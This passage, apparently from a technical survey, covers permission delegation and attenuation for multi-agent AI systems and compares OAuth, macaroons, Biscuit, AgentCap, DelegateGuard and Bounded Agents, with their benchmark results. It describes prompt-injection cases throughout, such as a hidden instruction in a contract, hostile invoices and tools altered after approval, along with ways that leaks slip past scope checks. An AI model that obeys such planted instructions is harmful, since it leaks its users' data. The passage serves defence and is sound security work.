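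Separate lists of resources and actions can permit more than the designer intended. The writer needs to read the directory and write to the mailbox, so its lists include both resources and both actions. That also allows it to read the mailbox and change the directory, although the company reserves directory changes for other staff. Muruaga's design has an optional map of which actions go with which resources. The October task would need either that map or narrower action types, such as "save a draft".

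### What the orchestrator has to hold

The orchestrator needs none of the four permissions for its own work. But if it holds none, its sub-agents get none either, because the formula intersects the orchestrator's permissions with each sub-agent's role. An agent that passes on its own authority must therefore hold every permission that any agent below it needs. The company split the October task so that no single agent would hold all four permissions, but this rule requires the orchestrator to hold them all.

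A separate issuing service can avoid this. The service stores the scope that the clerk approved and calculates each sub-agent's scope from that:

$$S_{\text{matcher}} = S_{\text{task}} \cap S_{\text{matcher's role}}$$

The orchestrator then needs only the right to ask the service to start a matcher. An attacker who takes over the orchestrator can still give the matcher bad instructions, but can't use the orchestrator to open the ledger directly.

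Having a service issue the credentials doesn't by itself reduce the permissions a parent agent needs. In *AgentKernel* (2026), a central program issues every sub-agent's credential, limits the length of the chain and ends the child's credential no later than the parent's. This stops a parent from forging a broad credential for its child. But the program also checks that the child's permissions are a strict subset of the parent's, so the parent must still hold every permission the child receives.

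Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a policy engine that issues permissions directly to whichever agent requests a tool call. A matcher could get its own permission to read the ledger without the orchestrator having one. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) goes further for data shared between organizations by limiting a sub-agent's credential to claims about who is acting and who delegated the work. The software that decides on the request looks up the corresponding rights in the agreement between the data's owner and its user.

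### OAuth token exchange

Most companies already have an issuing service of some kind, because they use OAuth. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out the standard way to trade one token for another. A token here is a piece of data that a program presents to a service to show what it may do. For the October task, the exchange could work as follows:

1. The orchestrator sends the authorization server a token that identifies the clerk, on whose behalf it is asking. It can add a second token that identifies the matcher, along with the service the matcher will use and the scope it wants.
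2. The server validates the tokens and applies the company's policy.
3. The server returns a new token, usually with an expiry time. In one of the standard's examples the token lasts a minute.
4. The matcher presents the new token to the ledger.

The second token lets the server name both the matcher and the clerk in the new token. Without it, the ledger can't tell the two apart. The standard's term for this is impersonation. If the matcher later exchanges the new token for one a helper can use, that token can list the helper, then the matcher, then any earlier agents, each nested inside the one before it.

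Token exchange records a delegation chain, but the standard only allows the new token to have a narrower scope than the old one and doesn't require it. Earlier agents in the chain are "informational only", and a service must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a call. Cancelling the old token need not cancel the new one, because the exchange creates no lasting link between them. When a request names several services and several scopes, it asks for every scope at every service, the same multiplication that gave the writer access to the mailbox.

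Engineers are now trying to fill these gaps, and the two proposals described here are still drafts. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles for preserving and validating a chain over successive exchanges, for which, according to the draft, the standard has no common rules. The profiles differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent agents that act for people across OAuth's different token formats.

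Ibrahim and Li (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Overlaying Governance*, that a token's contents don't change after the server issues it. They propose storing each delegation as an entry in a graph that software checks at every request. A condition such as "only inside the corporate network" could then stop an agent halfway through a task.

### Macaroons and Biscuit

An exchange requires contact with the server at every hand-off. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed macaroons (2014) to avoid this. A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict and pass on without contacting anyone. The restrictions, called caveats, are conditions that a request must satisfy.

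The method relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. Let $K$ be a secret key that only the ledger service knows, and $n$ a random number. The service creates a macaroon for October, and the orchestrator restricts it to reading:

$$\sigma_0 = \text{HMAC}(K,\, n)$$
$$\sigma_1 = \text{HMAC}(\sigma_0,\, \text{"month = October"})$$
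$$\sigma_2 = \text{HMAC}(\sigma_1,\, \text{"operation = read"})$$

Each code is the key for the next. The orchestrator receives $n$, the first caveat and $\sigma_1$. It adds the second caveat, calculates $\sigma_2$, and gives the matcher $n$, both caveats and $\sigma_2$, but not $\sigma_1$. The matcher can add a third caveat in the same way, but it can't remove the second, because the shorter list would need $\sigma_1$ as its code.

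When the matcher makes a request, the ledger service starts from $K$, recalculates the series and compares the last code with the one it received. Then it checks every caveat against the request. If two caveats limit the same thing, both must hold, so adding a later expiry date has no effect. A caveat can also require fresh proof from a different service, for example that the clerk is still logged in.

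Only a service that knows $K$ can verify a macaroon, so a company with many services must either use a separate macaroon for each service or share secrets between them. The orchestrator must also hold all the authority its sub-agents need, because it can only restrict what it has.

Biscuit, a later design, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The token's creator signs a first block of permissions with a private key, and any service with the matching public key can verify the token. Holders can add blocks that restrict the token. According to Biscuit's specification, each addition uses a temporary key pair that the holder should destroy immediately afterwards, and a sealed version of the token allows no further additions.

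Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) gives another reason for the new design. A macaroon's caveat is basically a string of bytes, so each developer has to invent and test a language for conditions. Biscuit includes a logic language that can express roles and hierarchies as well as simple limits. The Eclipse Foundation now hosts Biscuit.

### Tying a token to one agent

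A plain macaroon is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. If the matcher's token appears in an error log, whoever reads the log can read October's ledger until the token expires.

To stop a thief from using a stolen token, the company can tie each token to one workload, meaning one running program. Its platform gives each running agent a private key and a certificate, commonly through the SPIFFE standard. The issuing service writes the agent's identity into the token, and the agent proves at each use that it has the private key, which a thief with only the token can't do. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes that services ask the agent directly for this proof, which requires every agent to be reachable at a secure address.

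The protection fails if a thief with the token can also pass as the matcher. It also doesn't stop a hijacked matcher, which presents its own token and key. An agent can't simply hand a tied token to a sub-agent, because someone has to issue a new one for the new holder. That may bring back the trip to the server that macaroons were designed to avoid.

### Checking the chain back to the human

When a sub-agent presents a delegated permission, the receiving service must verify that every earlier grant was valid. In AgentCap, the software in front of the tools starts from the last grant and works backwards. At each link it checks the signature, compares the grant with a stored copy of the parent's limits, and looks for a revocation. Finally, it checks that the policy engine signed the first grant. It repeats all of these checks at every use, following Saltzer and Schroeder's advice about relying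 on remembered results. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured a median time of 0.15 milliseconds for a three-level chain.

That chain ends at the policy engine, so the first grant must also record which person's request it serves. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* does this by deriving the first token from the user's login.

Checking that one grant is narrower than another may be difficult. A program can easily confirm that October falls within 2026 or that three calls are fewer than five, but it can't easily tell whether "drafts about disputed amounts" falls within "drafts about mismatches". *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* states in a footnote that this test depends on the domain, so each service has to define what "narrower" means for its own permissions.

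### What three 2026 designs narrow

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a third design for agents, alongside Bounded Agents and AgentCap. All three enforce limits outside the model, but they limit different things at a hand-off.

| Design | What the child's grant must do |
|---|---|
| DelegateGuard | stay within the parent's purpose, data labels, operations and destinations, with less delegation depth |
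| Bounded Agents | stay within the parent's resources, action types, data classifications and budgets, and keep all its prohibitions |
| AgentCap | keep the same action and resource, with no more calls or time and less delegation depth |

Delegation depth is the number of further hand-offs that a grant allows. Since AgentCap keeps the resource the same at each hand-off, an agent with access to the whole ledger can't pass on access to only the October entries. The policy engine would have to issue an October-only permission from the start.

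#### DelegateGuard

In Tran-Truong and colleagues' main example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarize a confidential contract, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting to a worker. The orchestrator may send text to the user or to an internal store, but the worker's grant lets it send text only to the user. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send its restrictive covenants to an outside web address. DelegateGuard blocks the worker from sending them because the address isn't in its grant, and also stops the orchestrator from adding the address to the grant when it creates the worker.

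The benchmark had 45 attacks on five office workflows. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, attempted the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of them respectively, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this result was certain, since each attack required something outside the grant. In longer conversations with Qwen, where the agent could revise its plan after a refusal, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it. The agents completed all 45 runs that had no attack.

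A harder test used 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the granted authority. Eighteen attacks leaked data when there was no defence, compared with three when DelegateGuard was used. An ordinary list of approved destinations also reduced the number to three, so attenuation did not lower it further. Attenuation did help in ten other cases, which the list allowed and DelegateGuard blocked. In these cases, a worker either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong data to an approved destination.

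#### Bounded Agents

Muruaga adds six budgets to the scope: delegation depth, total potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, movement between domains and computing cost. The company gives each resource $r$ a damage score, $blast(r)$, between 0 and 1. If agent $p_i$ has a damage ceiling $\beta_{\max}$ and the chain has already used $\beta_{\text{used}}$, the agent can reach

$$BR(p_i) = \{\, r \in R(S(p_i)) : blast(r) \le \beta_{\max}(p_i) - \beta_{\text{used}}(p_i) \,\}$$

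Suppose the October run has a ceiling of 1, the ledger scores 0.5, and earlier actions have used 0.6. A new matcher has only 0.4 left, so it can't open the ledger even though the ledger is in its scope.

Muruaga proves that an agent's reach can stay the same or shrink at each hand-off, but can't grow, written as $BR(p_i) \subseteq BR(p_{i-1})$. This holds because reach depends on scope and remaining budget, and neither can grow. The proof requires each child to inherit what its parent has already spent. Otherwise, a parent near its limit could create a child with a fresh budget.

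Muruaga tested the implementation on 99 delegation chains of two to eight hand-offs, and it gave the expected answer each time, allowing 23 and refusing 76. Another test simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call into 609 AgentDojo cases. Bounded Agents stopped every attack that tried to send data or money out, whereas without it these attacks succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the category. Most of that protection came from rules against combining actions, not from narrowing authority at hand-offs. In ordinary AgentDojo runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Bounded Agents reduced the share of user tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving high-impact actions.

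#### AgentCap

An AgentCap token covers one action on one resource, for one agent in one session. In the banking policy, for example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. Before issuing the token, the policy engine checks where the recipient's name came from, and refuses if the name appears only in untrusted content. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 injection attacks.

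| Benchmark and model | Attacks succeeding without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

These results are good and the drawbacks are moderate, but each result comes from a single run and no attacker adapted to the defence. Both benchmarks test single agents, so they provide little evidence about delegation. That evidence comes from controlled scenarios in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

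### The broker experiment

*Delegation Without Trust* offers the most direct comparison between narrowed grants and a shared credential. Dantuluri and Sundi, who wrote it, work for VotalAI, a company that sells a security product built on the same principles. They assume an attacker completely controls an agent's model and ask whether the agent can still exceed its delegated authority.

They derive eight requirements from four threats: confused deputies, stolen tokens, injections that gain extra permissions, and compromised sub-agents. They then compare the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the default behaviour of three agent frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen.

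| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Every grant traces back to a human | no | partly |
| Each hand-off can only narrow authority | no | no |
| A token works only for the workload that received it | no | partly |
| Tokens are short-lived | no | yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | no | partly |
| Revocation reaches enforcement points promptly | no | partly |
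| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | no | no |
| Software outside the model makes the decisions | no | partly |

Dantuluri and Sundi ran a test agent in LangGraph, but for CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code, and for MCP they read the specification. Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit supports their finding about LangGraph. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are not presented as authorization systems, and developers can add controls themselves.

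They also rated nine existing standards and found that none meets all eight requirements. They credit only Macaroons and Biscuit with fully enforcing attenuation, and only SPIFFE with fully providing automatic key changes. No standard ensures that each hand-off produces a token that is narrower, short-lived, tied to the new agent and subject to checks outside the model.

Their broker, about 160 lines of Python, does combine them. At each hand-off, it exchanges the parent's token for a narrower one and binds the new token to the sub-agent. It also checks every tool call, logs the delegation chain, and, when someone revokes a grant, cancels all later grants in the chain. It blocked the four threats, all of which succeeded against a default system with one shared credential. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds,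 negligible compared with a model's response time.

To measure how much a compromised sub-agent could do, Dantuluri and Sundi built a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, each pairing a tool with a resource, and generated 2,000 random delegations. The sub-agent could always perform all 8,100 actions with the shared credential, but with the broker it could perform exactly those in its assigned task, an average of 1.5.

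Both numbers follow from the setup, since the shared credential covered everything by definition and 1.5 was the average size of the generated tasks. Dantuluri and Sundi emphasize the ratio less than the pattern that reach depends on the task under the broker but grows with the environment under a shared credential. That pattern seems right, and it would hold for any system that enforces narrow grants correctly. But the experiment gave every sub-agent exactly the permissions its task required and had no live model doing real work, so it can't show how often agents would lack a permission they needed. The code also isn't public.

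### Misuse within the scope

The broker can block a confused deputy only when the misuse falls outside that agent's grant. If a hostile invoice makes the matcher report a false amount, the writer will still save a draft for that amount, because its grant allows it to save drafts to the right supplier.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a general version of this for any system that checks the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but not the content. If such a system allows an agent to send harmless text to a destination that outsiders can see, it must also allow the agent to send a secret there, because the two requests are identical in everything it checks. All nine leaks that remained in their longer conversations happened this way, through comments on code that outsiders could read. A monitor that examined the content stopped every leak in the test of 26 attacks,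 but it also blocked four of five legitimate messages.

The same problem arises with attacks that do direct harm. On InjecAgent, Muruaga's system stopped all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of the 510 direct-harm attacks, because each needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take. AgentCap's check on where a value came from can stop some of these attacks, such as a payment to an account number found only in an invoice. It can't protect the amounts in the October drafts this way, because the supplier's invoice is the proper source for one of them.

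### Someone still has to choose the narrower scope

Attenuation sets an upper limit on what a parent may pass on. If the orchestrator gives the matcher all four October permissions, and the matcher's role includes them, the hand-off satisfies the formula without narrowing anything. The orchestrator may do this because it can't predict what the matcher will need. A system has the same difficulty when it derives a task's scope from the clerk's request.

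The choice of first grant matters more than any other part of these designs. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the first grant, 30 of their 45 attacks succeeded, even though DelegateGuard enforced the grant perfectly. When they left out the permission to send, all 45 legitimate runs failed.

*Subjects, Not Authors* proposes that the data owner and the agent dividing the work each decide part of the scope. A data owner doesn't know how another company's agents will split their work, but does know which fields they may use, for what purpose and through how many hand-offs. The owner therefore sets the maximum scope, and the agent dividing the work chooses a narrower one within it. This is reasonable given what each knows, but the agent choosing the narrower scope is a language model that may have read hostile text. *Subjects, Not Authors* leaves the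 best balance between security and usefulness to a future experiment.

Granting an agent too few permissions can also have lasting effects. AgentCap keeps a trust score for each agent, starting at 0.8 by default, and multiplies it by 0.7 after every refused request. After two refusals the agent loses its permission to change anything, and after three, when the score is 0.274, it loses all its permissions. This contains an attacker probing for gaps, but it would also shut out an honest agent that lacked one permission and kept retrying.

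## Why is the right scope hard to define when inputs are many, changing and of unknown quality?

Attenuation preserves any mistakes in the first grant, so somebody still has to work out what the task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues give three reasons this is harder for an agent than for an ordinary program. The right policy depends on a task that can change partway through. Deciding and acting aren't clearly separated, so it isn't obvious where a system should check the policy. And a useful agent has to take some of its instructions from what it reads.

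### The linked issue

In their GitLab example, an agent that may open issue 745 and comment on it is then asked to "summarize issue 745 for me". It still needs to open the issue but no longer needs to comment, so the right scope becomes smaller.

A good summary would also cover any issue that 745 depends on, such as issue 802. The user never mentioned issue 802, so a system that set the scope from the request would block access to it. The wider scope is legitimate, but the reason for it is a line in issue 745 that anyone who can edit that issue could have written. An attacker could add a similar line pointing to an outside web page and use that page to give the agent more instructions.

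Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a useful adjustment differs from a prompt injection in where the text that caused the change came from and how large the change is. A policy could use both criteria by letting the agent read any issue that GitLab's own dependency field lists within the same project and requiring the user's approval for anything else. That would handle issue 802, but only because someone anticipated that issues have dependencies. The scope also grows quickly. If every issue depends on three others, an agent that follows the links for three steps reads 40 issues.

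Web pages have a similar problem because they load code from other sites while they run. The page's owner lists the sites that may supply scripts, and the browser limits what each script can do. Agents have no good equivalent. An instruction's source is hard to establish, and limiting what an instruction can do often relies on training the model to rank instructions by source. Nobody in the page owner's role decides beforehand which outside instructions are acceptable.

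### Where software can check the policy

A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks can't express "only issue 745", because a click at a given point on the screen might open an issue or delete it. A rule in everyday terms, such as "don't share anything sensitive", expresses what the user wants, but an enforcement point can't determine what counts as sensitive.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that works between these levels. It checks the messages the browser sends to the website, which show what the agent is trying to do regardless of where it clicked. The system needs information from the website's developers, and software still has to translate the user's request into rules about those messages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that the formal policy produced by such a translation should agree with the user's words on every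 decision that could arise. Nobody can check this demanding standard directly, because the words are ambiguous.

### Instructions that an agent needs

A shopping agent should follow an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such cases. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each requires the agent to revise its plan after seeing some result, and each contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The researchers combined these tasks with planted attacks to make 560 security tests.

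They found that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require this kind of replanning. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan. Agents using CaMeL or other defences that rely on an initial plan completed far fewer tasks on AgentDyn. Some filters that remove instructions from outside text brought task completion close to zero because they also removed helpful instructions. The researchers judged that none of the nine defences in the main comparison, which used GPT-4o, performed well enough for real use.

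GPT-4o is an old model, and a benchmark in which every task needs replanning probably overstates the problem for routine office work. AgentDojo understates the problem, and many of the good results for permission scoping come from it, including those of PAuth and AgenTRIM. These results therefore apply best to tasks that a system can plan from the request.

### Many inputs

The count of 177,436 agent tools that Surapani and colleagues cite comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of tools, for MCP servers, which are programs that each offer agents one or more tools. The search found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, unpopular entries and code that wasn't an MCP server left 19,388 servers, whose documentation listed the 177,436 tools. The count excludes private tools.

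From November 2024 to February 2026, tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% to 65% of use, which Stein estimated from downloads. Downloads don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Tools that give access to an open-ended environment, such as a web browser, made up 14% of all tools but 45% of downloads. These are the hardest to scope, because permission to use a browser covers almost anything a person can do online.

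An agent chooses among far fewer than 177,436 tools at once. The average AgentDyn task offers 33, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo. Even this increase seems to have hurt Progent, a defence that adjusts an agent's access to tools while the agent works. Progent lost much of its usefulness on AgentDyn, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate policies for a larger set of tools.

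Tool documentation often gives little help in defining scope. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools and found that 7% of their descriptions mentioned security restrictions, misuse or limits on access. A system such as Conseca, which writes its policy partly from tool documentation, would have to infer the missing security information.

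Each tool description is also an input to the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents a labelling scheme in which, in the basic version, a model's response takes on the labels of every message and tool description the model received. Adding a tool from an untrusted provider can therefore lower trust in the agent's output even if the agent never calls the tool.

### Inputs that change

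A scope that is right when someone approves it may be wrong a week later. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a tool called Daily Wallpaper. After the user has approved it, the provider alters it to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload the matching files. The name and version number stay the same, so the software doesn't prompt the user to approve it again.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often entries change in the official MCP registry, which held 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, the meaning or destination changed while every identifier stayed the same, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the user's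 software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so these figures don't include changes in what the tools do.

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks while holding the version numbers fixed. Seven of the tools began to give different responses.

Most entries are stable, though. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. Extrapolating from the daily rate of change would have predicted 35.8%, three times too high, because the same few servers kept changing. The most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. A company that uses a dozen stable tools may therefore see few changes in a year, but a single volatile tool could need constant attention.

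Physical systems change faster. In *Low-Altitude Agentic Networks*, Chong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider groups of drones that share a mission. A drone with the right software to track a target may be unable to do so once a building blocks its view or its battery runs low. A system relying on an old record could still assign it the job. Reporting every change would avoid this but use up communication capacity that the mission needs. Chong and colleagues suggest regular reports, extra reports after important events, and a fresh check just before a critical assignment.

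Naming a particular drone in a permission's scope may therefore be a mistake. A better scope would allow readings from "whichever drone currently has a clear view". But the enforcement point then has to identify that drone, and it depends on the drones' own reports to do so.

### Where data came from and whether it is true

Suppose supplier 31 signs its invoice for $1,450 with a cryptographic key. The company can prove who sent the invoice and that nobody altered it on the way, but it still doesn't know whether $1,450 is the right amount. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about signed documentation: the signature shows where the documentation came from, but not that it is safe or correct.

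Some tasks consist of judging content that may be dishonest. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews a scientific paper. The score has to depend on the paper, so the system can't block the paper from affecting it. But the score should reflect the quality of the research, not anything the authors added to influence the reviewer. Removing hidden instructions isn't enough, because a paper can mislead a reviewer without containing any.

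Trusted sources can also contain false information. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that attackers may insert it into a trusted database, and every agent that consults the database will then repeat it.

Reputation and other signals, such as size and age, are poor guides to the security of any particular MCP server. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses and found no correlation between the number of weaknesses and the number of GitHub stars, a common measure of popularity. Popular servers did somewhat better after allowing for size and age, but a model that combined popularity, size, age, maintenance and licensing explained only about 5% of the variation.

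The scan was also unreliable. When Kraishan checked 294 of its warnings by hand, 56% were correct. For command injection, where an attacker gets a tool to run commands, only 17% were. An automatic quality score would contain the same kinds of errors, and an agent that lost authority after every warning would often lose it because of a false one.

### The arithmetic of many sources

Suppose an agent's work depends on $n$ sources, and each is sound with independent probability $p$. The probability that all of them are sound is

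$$P(\text{all sound}) = p^n$$

If each source is independently sound 99% of the time, the probability that all of them are sound is 0.82 with 20 sources, 0.37 with 100 and 0.007 with 500. For a 95% chance that all 500 are sound, each could be unsound only about once in 10,000 times.

Independence is a strong assumption, because several price feeds may copy one exchange and many suppliers may use the same invoicing software. Stein notes that many agents also run on the same underlying models, so a fault in one model can affect every agent that uses it. The next table keeps each source at 0.99 but changes how errors occur. In the middle column, half of each source's errors come from a fault that affects every source at once.

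| Sources | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

When errors are correlated, all the sources are more likely to be sound, but failures are much larger. With 500 sources, an average of five are unsound whether errors are independent or fully shared. If errors are independent, the agent nearly always has a few bad sources. If they are fully shared, it usually has none, but one time in a hundred all 500 are wrong and agree with one another.

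These calculations assume that errors are accidental, but an attacker chooses which source to corrupt and will look for the one that matters most. The average quality of the sources is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an attack.

### When doubt lowers authority

A system could respond by reducing an agent's authority whenever it reads something doubtful. Biba described this idea, the low-water-mark policy, in a 1977 report for the MITRE Corporation. Every program and every piece of data has an integrity level, which records how far the system trusts it. In the notation of *Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks* (2016), when a program $s$ reads data $o$, the program's level becomes

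$$i(s) = \min\big(i(s),\, i(o)\big)$$

The program may read anything, but its integrity level can only fall. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this rule to agents, so an agent that has read untrusted data can no longer authorize an action that requires high integrity. If the payment system requires high integrity, an agent that has read an untrusted invoice can't make payments, even if text in the invoice leads it to try.

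Suppose 1% of sources are unsound, and the system recognizes all of them and removes authority only from agents that read one. If 1,000 agents each read 100 independent sources, about 634 would lose their authority. If each read 500, about 993 would. Most would lose it if each read at least 69.

Communication between agents makes this worse, because a message carries its sender's level. If 20 agents each read 20 sources and don't communicate, each agent has an 82% chance of keeping its authority. If they all exchange messages freely, a single bad source lowers the whole group's authority, and the chance of keeping it falls below 2%.

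A real system would stop even more agents, because it can't recognize unsound sources. It has to label data by origin, so it treats every supplier's invoice as untrusted, including those from honest suppliers. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an extreme case where an agent works through a screen that mixes trusted and untrusted content. If the system treats the whole screen as untrusted, nothing can hijack the agent, but the agent can't do anything useful.

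In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how such labels spread. Their labels mark sensitive data instead of untrusted data but follow the same kind of rule, in which an agent takes on the most restrictive label it meets and never loses it. They ran 1,000 artificial tasks, each with 20 tool calls divided among five agents, and counted the calls that introduced the restrictive label or ran under it, because a policy might block those.

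In a star layout, every message passes through an orchestrator. With four sensitive calls per task, this layout put about 5 percentage points more calls under the label than a layout with only the direct links each task needed. A hierarchy added about 4 points and a ring about 3, and no layout prevented the spread entirely. The differences are modest, but they mean that an orchestrator makes orders easier to trace and also helps labels spread. Adding agents reduced the spread but made the system more work to monitor, because a fully connected group of 5 agents has 10 links and a group of 20 has 190.

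Software can reduce unnecessary labels by estimating which inputs affected each action. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that FIDES, which assumes that every input matters, raised an alarm in 94 of 140 cases where the untrusted data had no effect. *Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs mattered. With an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9%. This is a useful improvement, but it gives up the certainty of treating every input as relevant.

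Without such a rule, the 634 agents keep their authority and continue to act with at least one unsound input each. Many of these inputs would do no harm, because they are irrelevant or only slightly wrong. But a single false notice of new bank details is enough to redirect a payment if the agent that reads it can pay suppliers. The choice is between stopping many agents that would have done no damage and letting a few do serious damage. Stopping seems right for agents that make payments, but probably not for those that write drafts a person will read anyway.

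### Separating the sources

A company can limit what each source affects instead of stopping a whole agent. If 100 suppliers send invoices, it could start a separate agent for each supplier and give it access only to that supplier's ledger entries. A hostile invoice could then spoil only that supplier's results. The company would have to pay for 100 agents and create and remove their permissions correctly.

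This works because the October task can be split by supplier. A forecast of next month's cash depends on all 100 invoices, so some agent has to combine them. If five agents read 20 invoices each, about four of them would have only sound inputs on average. But the agent that adds up their results depends on all 100 invoices, and the chance that every invoice is sound is still 0.37.

Having a separate model read the data doesn't make the data more trustworthy either. In *SPA* (2026), a quarantined model's output has the same integrity as the data the model read. Otherwise an attacker could get false data trusted by passing it through that model.

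### Accepting only typed fields

Typed fields keep out written instructions with few drawbacks where they suit the work, but they let false values through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends rejecting any input that fails explicit criteria instead of trying to clean it. A company could refuse an invoice with a negative amount or a date in the wrong month.

Tighter limits would catch more false values, such as an amount ten times the supplier's usual bill, but they would also reject correct but unusual invoices. Under the low-water-mark policy, the agent would still lose authority after reading typed fields unless someone had decided that a valid number was safe enough for the task.

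### Requiring sources to agree

Suppose each of 100 facts comes from three independent sources instead of one, and the system accepts any value that at least two of them give. It gets a fact wrong, or gets no answer, only if two or more of the three sources are unsound:

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

The probability that all 100 facts are right rises from 0.37 to 0.97. In theory, this is the largest improvement any of these remedies offers, but it requires 300 sources. Using two sources per fact and requiring them to agree needs fewer sources but often stops the work, because with 100 facts there is an 87% chance that at least one pair contains an unsound source.

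The benefit depends heavily on the sources' errors being independent. If half of each source's errors come from a fault it shares with the other two, the probability that all 100 facts are right falls to 0.60. Three news sites that copy one agency's report count as roughly one source.

An attacker can also fake agreement by setting up several accounts and making the same claim from each, which is called a Sybil attack. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) therefore proposes a design that raises a stored memory's authority only when at least two independent parties support it. The parties must use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate organizations. The design doesn't rely on the memory's recorded history to show independence, because an attacker may be able to manipulate it.

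Many facts don't have three sources. For example, only the supplier knows what it meant to charge. The October task already compares the invoice with the ledger, and when the two disagree, the company has to ask the supplier. A company can often buy more sensors, but three from the same manufacturer may all fail in the same heat.

### Promoting checked data

A system that lowers the authority of data needs some way to raise it again. Security researchers call this endorsement, or treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. *ClawMMU* (2026) gives each new memory the lowest authority of anything that went into it, and only the owner can raise that authority. This prevents an agent from promoting its own data, but someone has to check the data before it is promoted.

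Suppose a check catches 90% of unsound sources and never rejects a sound one. The probability that all accepted sources are sound then rises from 0.37 to 0.90 for 100 sources, and from 0.007 to 0.60 for 500. Such a check helps a lot, but 500 sources are still too many to trust together without further protection.

ProbeID, from Chen and colleagues, is one such check for tools. When a company first approves a tool, ProbeID records its responses to a set of test requests. Later it resends a secret selection of those requests and compares the answers. In a test with a working agent, some tools had changed their behaviour while keeping their descriptions. ProbeID reduced the tasks affected by false data from 15 out of 16 to 9. The agent completed as many tasks either way, so a company that measured only task completion would not have noticed the problem.

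Each check requires extra calls to the tool, and ProbeID misses any change that the test requests don't reveal. Two altered tools in the experiments answered every stored request correctly and always passed. A tool that secretly copied the user's messages elsewhere would also pass if its answers stayed the same. The original recording is useless if the tool was already malicious when it was made.

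Approval also has to end when the data changes. Bharti suggests tying each approval to a fingerprint of the exact text, so that any edit triggers a new check. In the MCP registry, this would have meant about 39 checks a day during the last month of the study. Rechecking only the 5% of entries that had changed most in the past would have required fewer checks, but it would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next.

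### Asking a person

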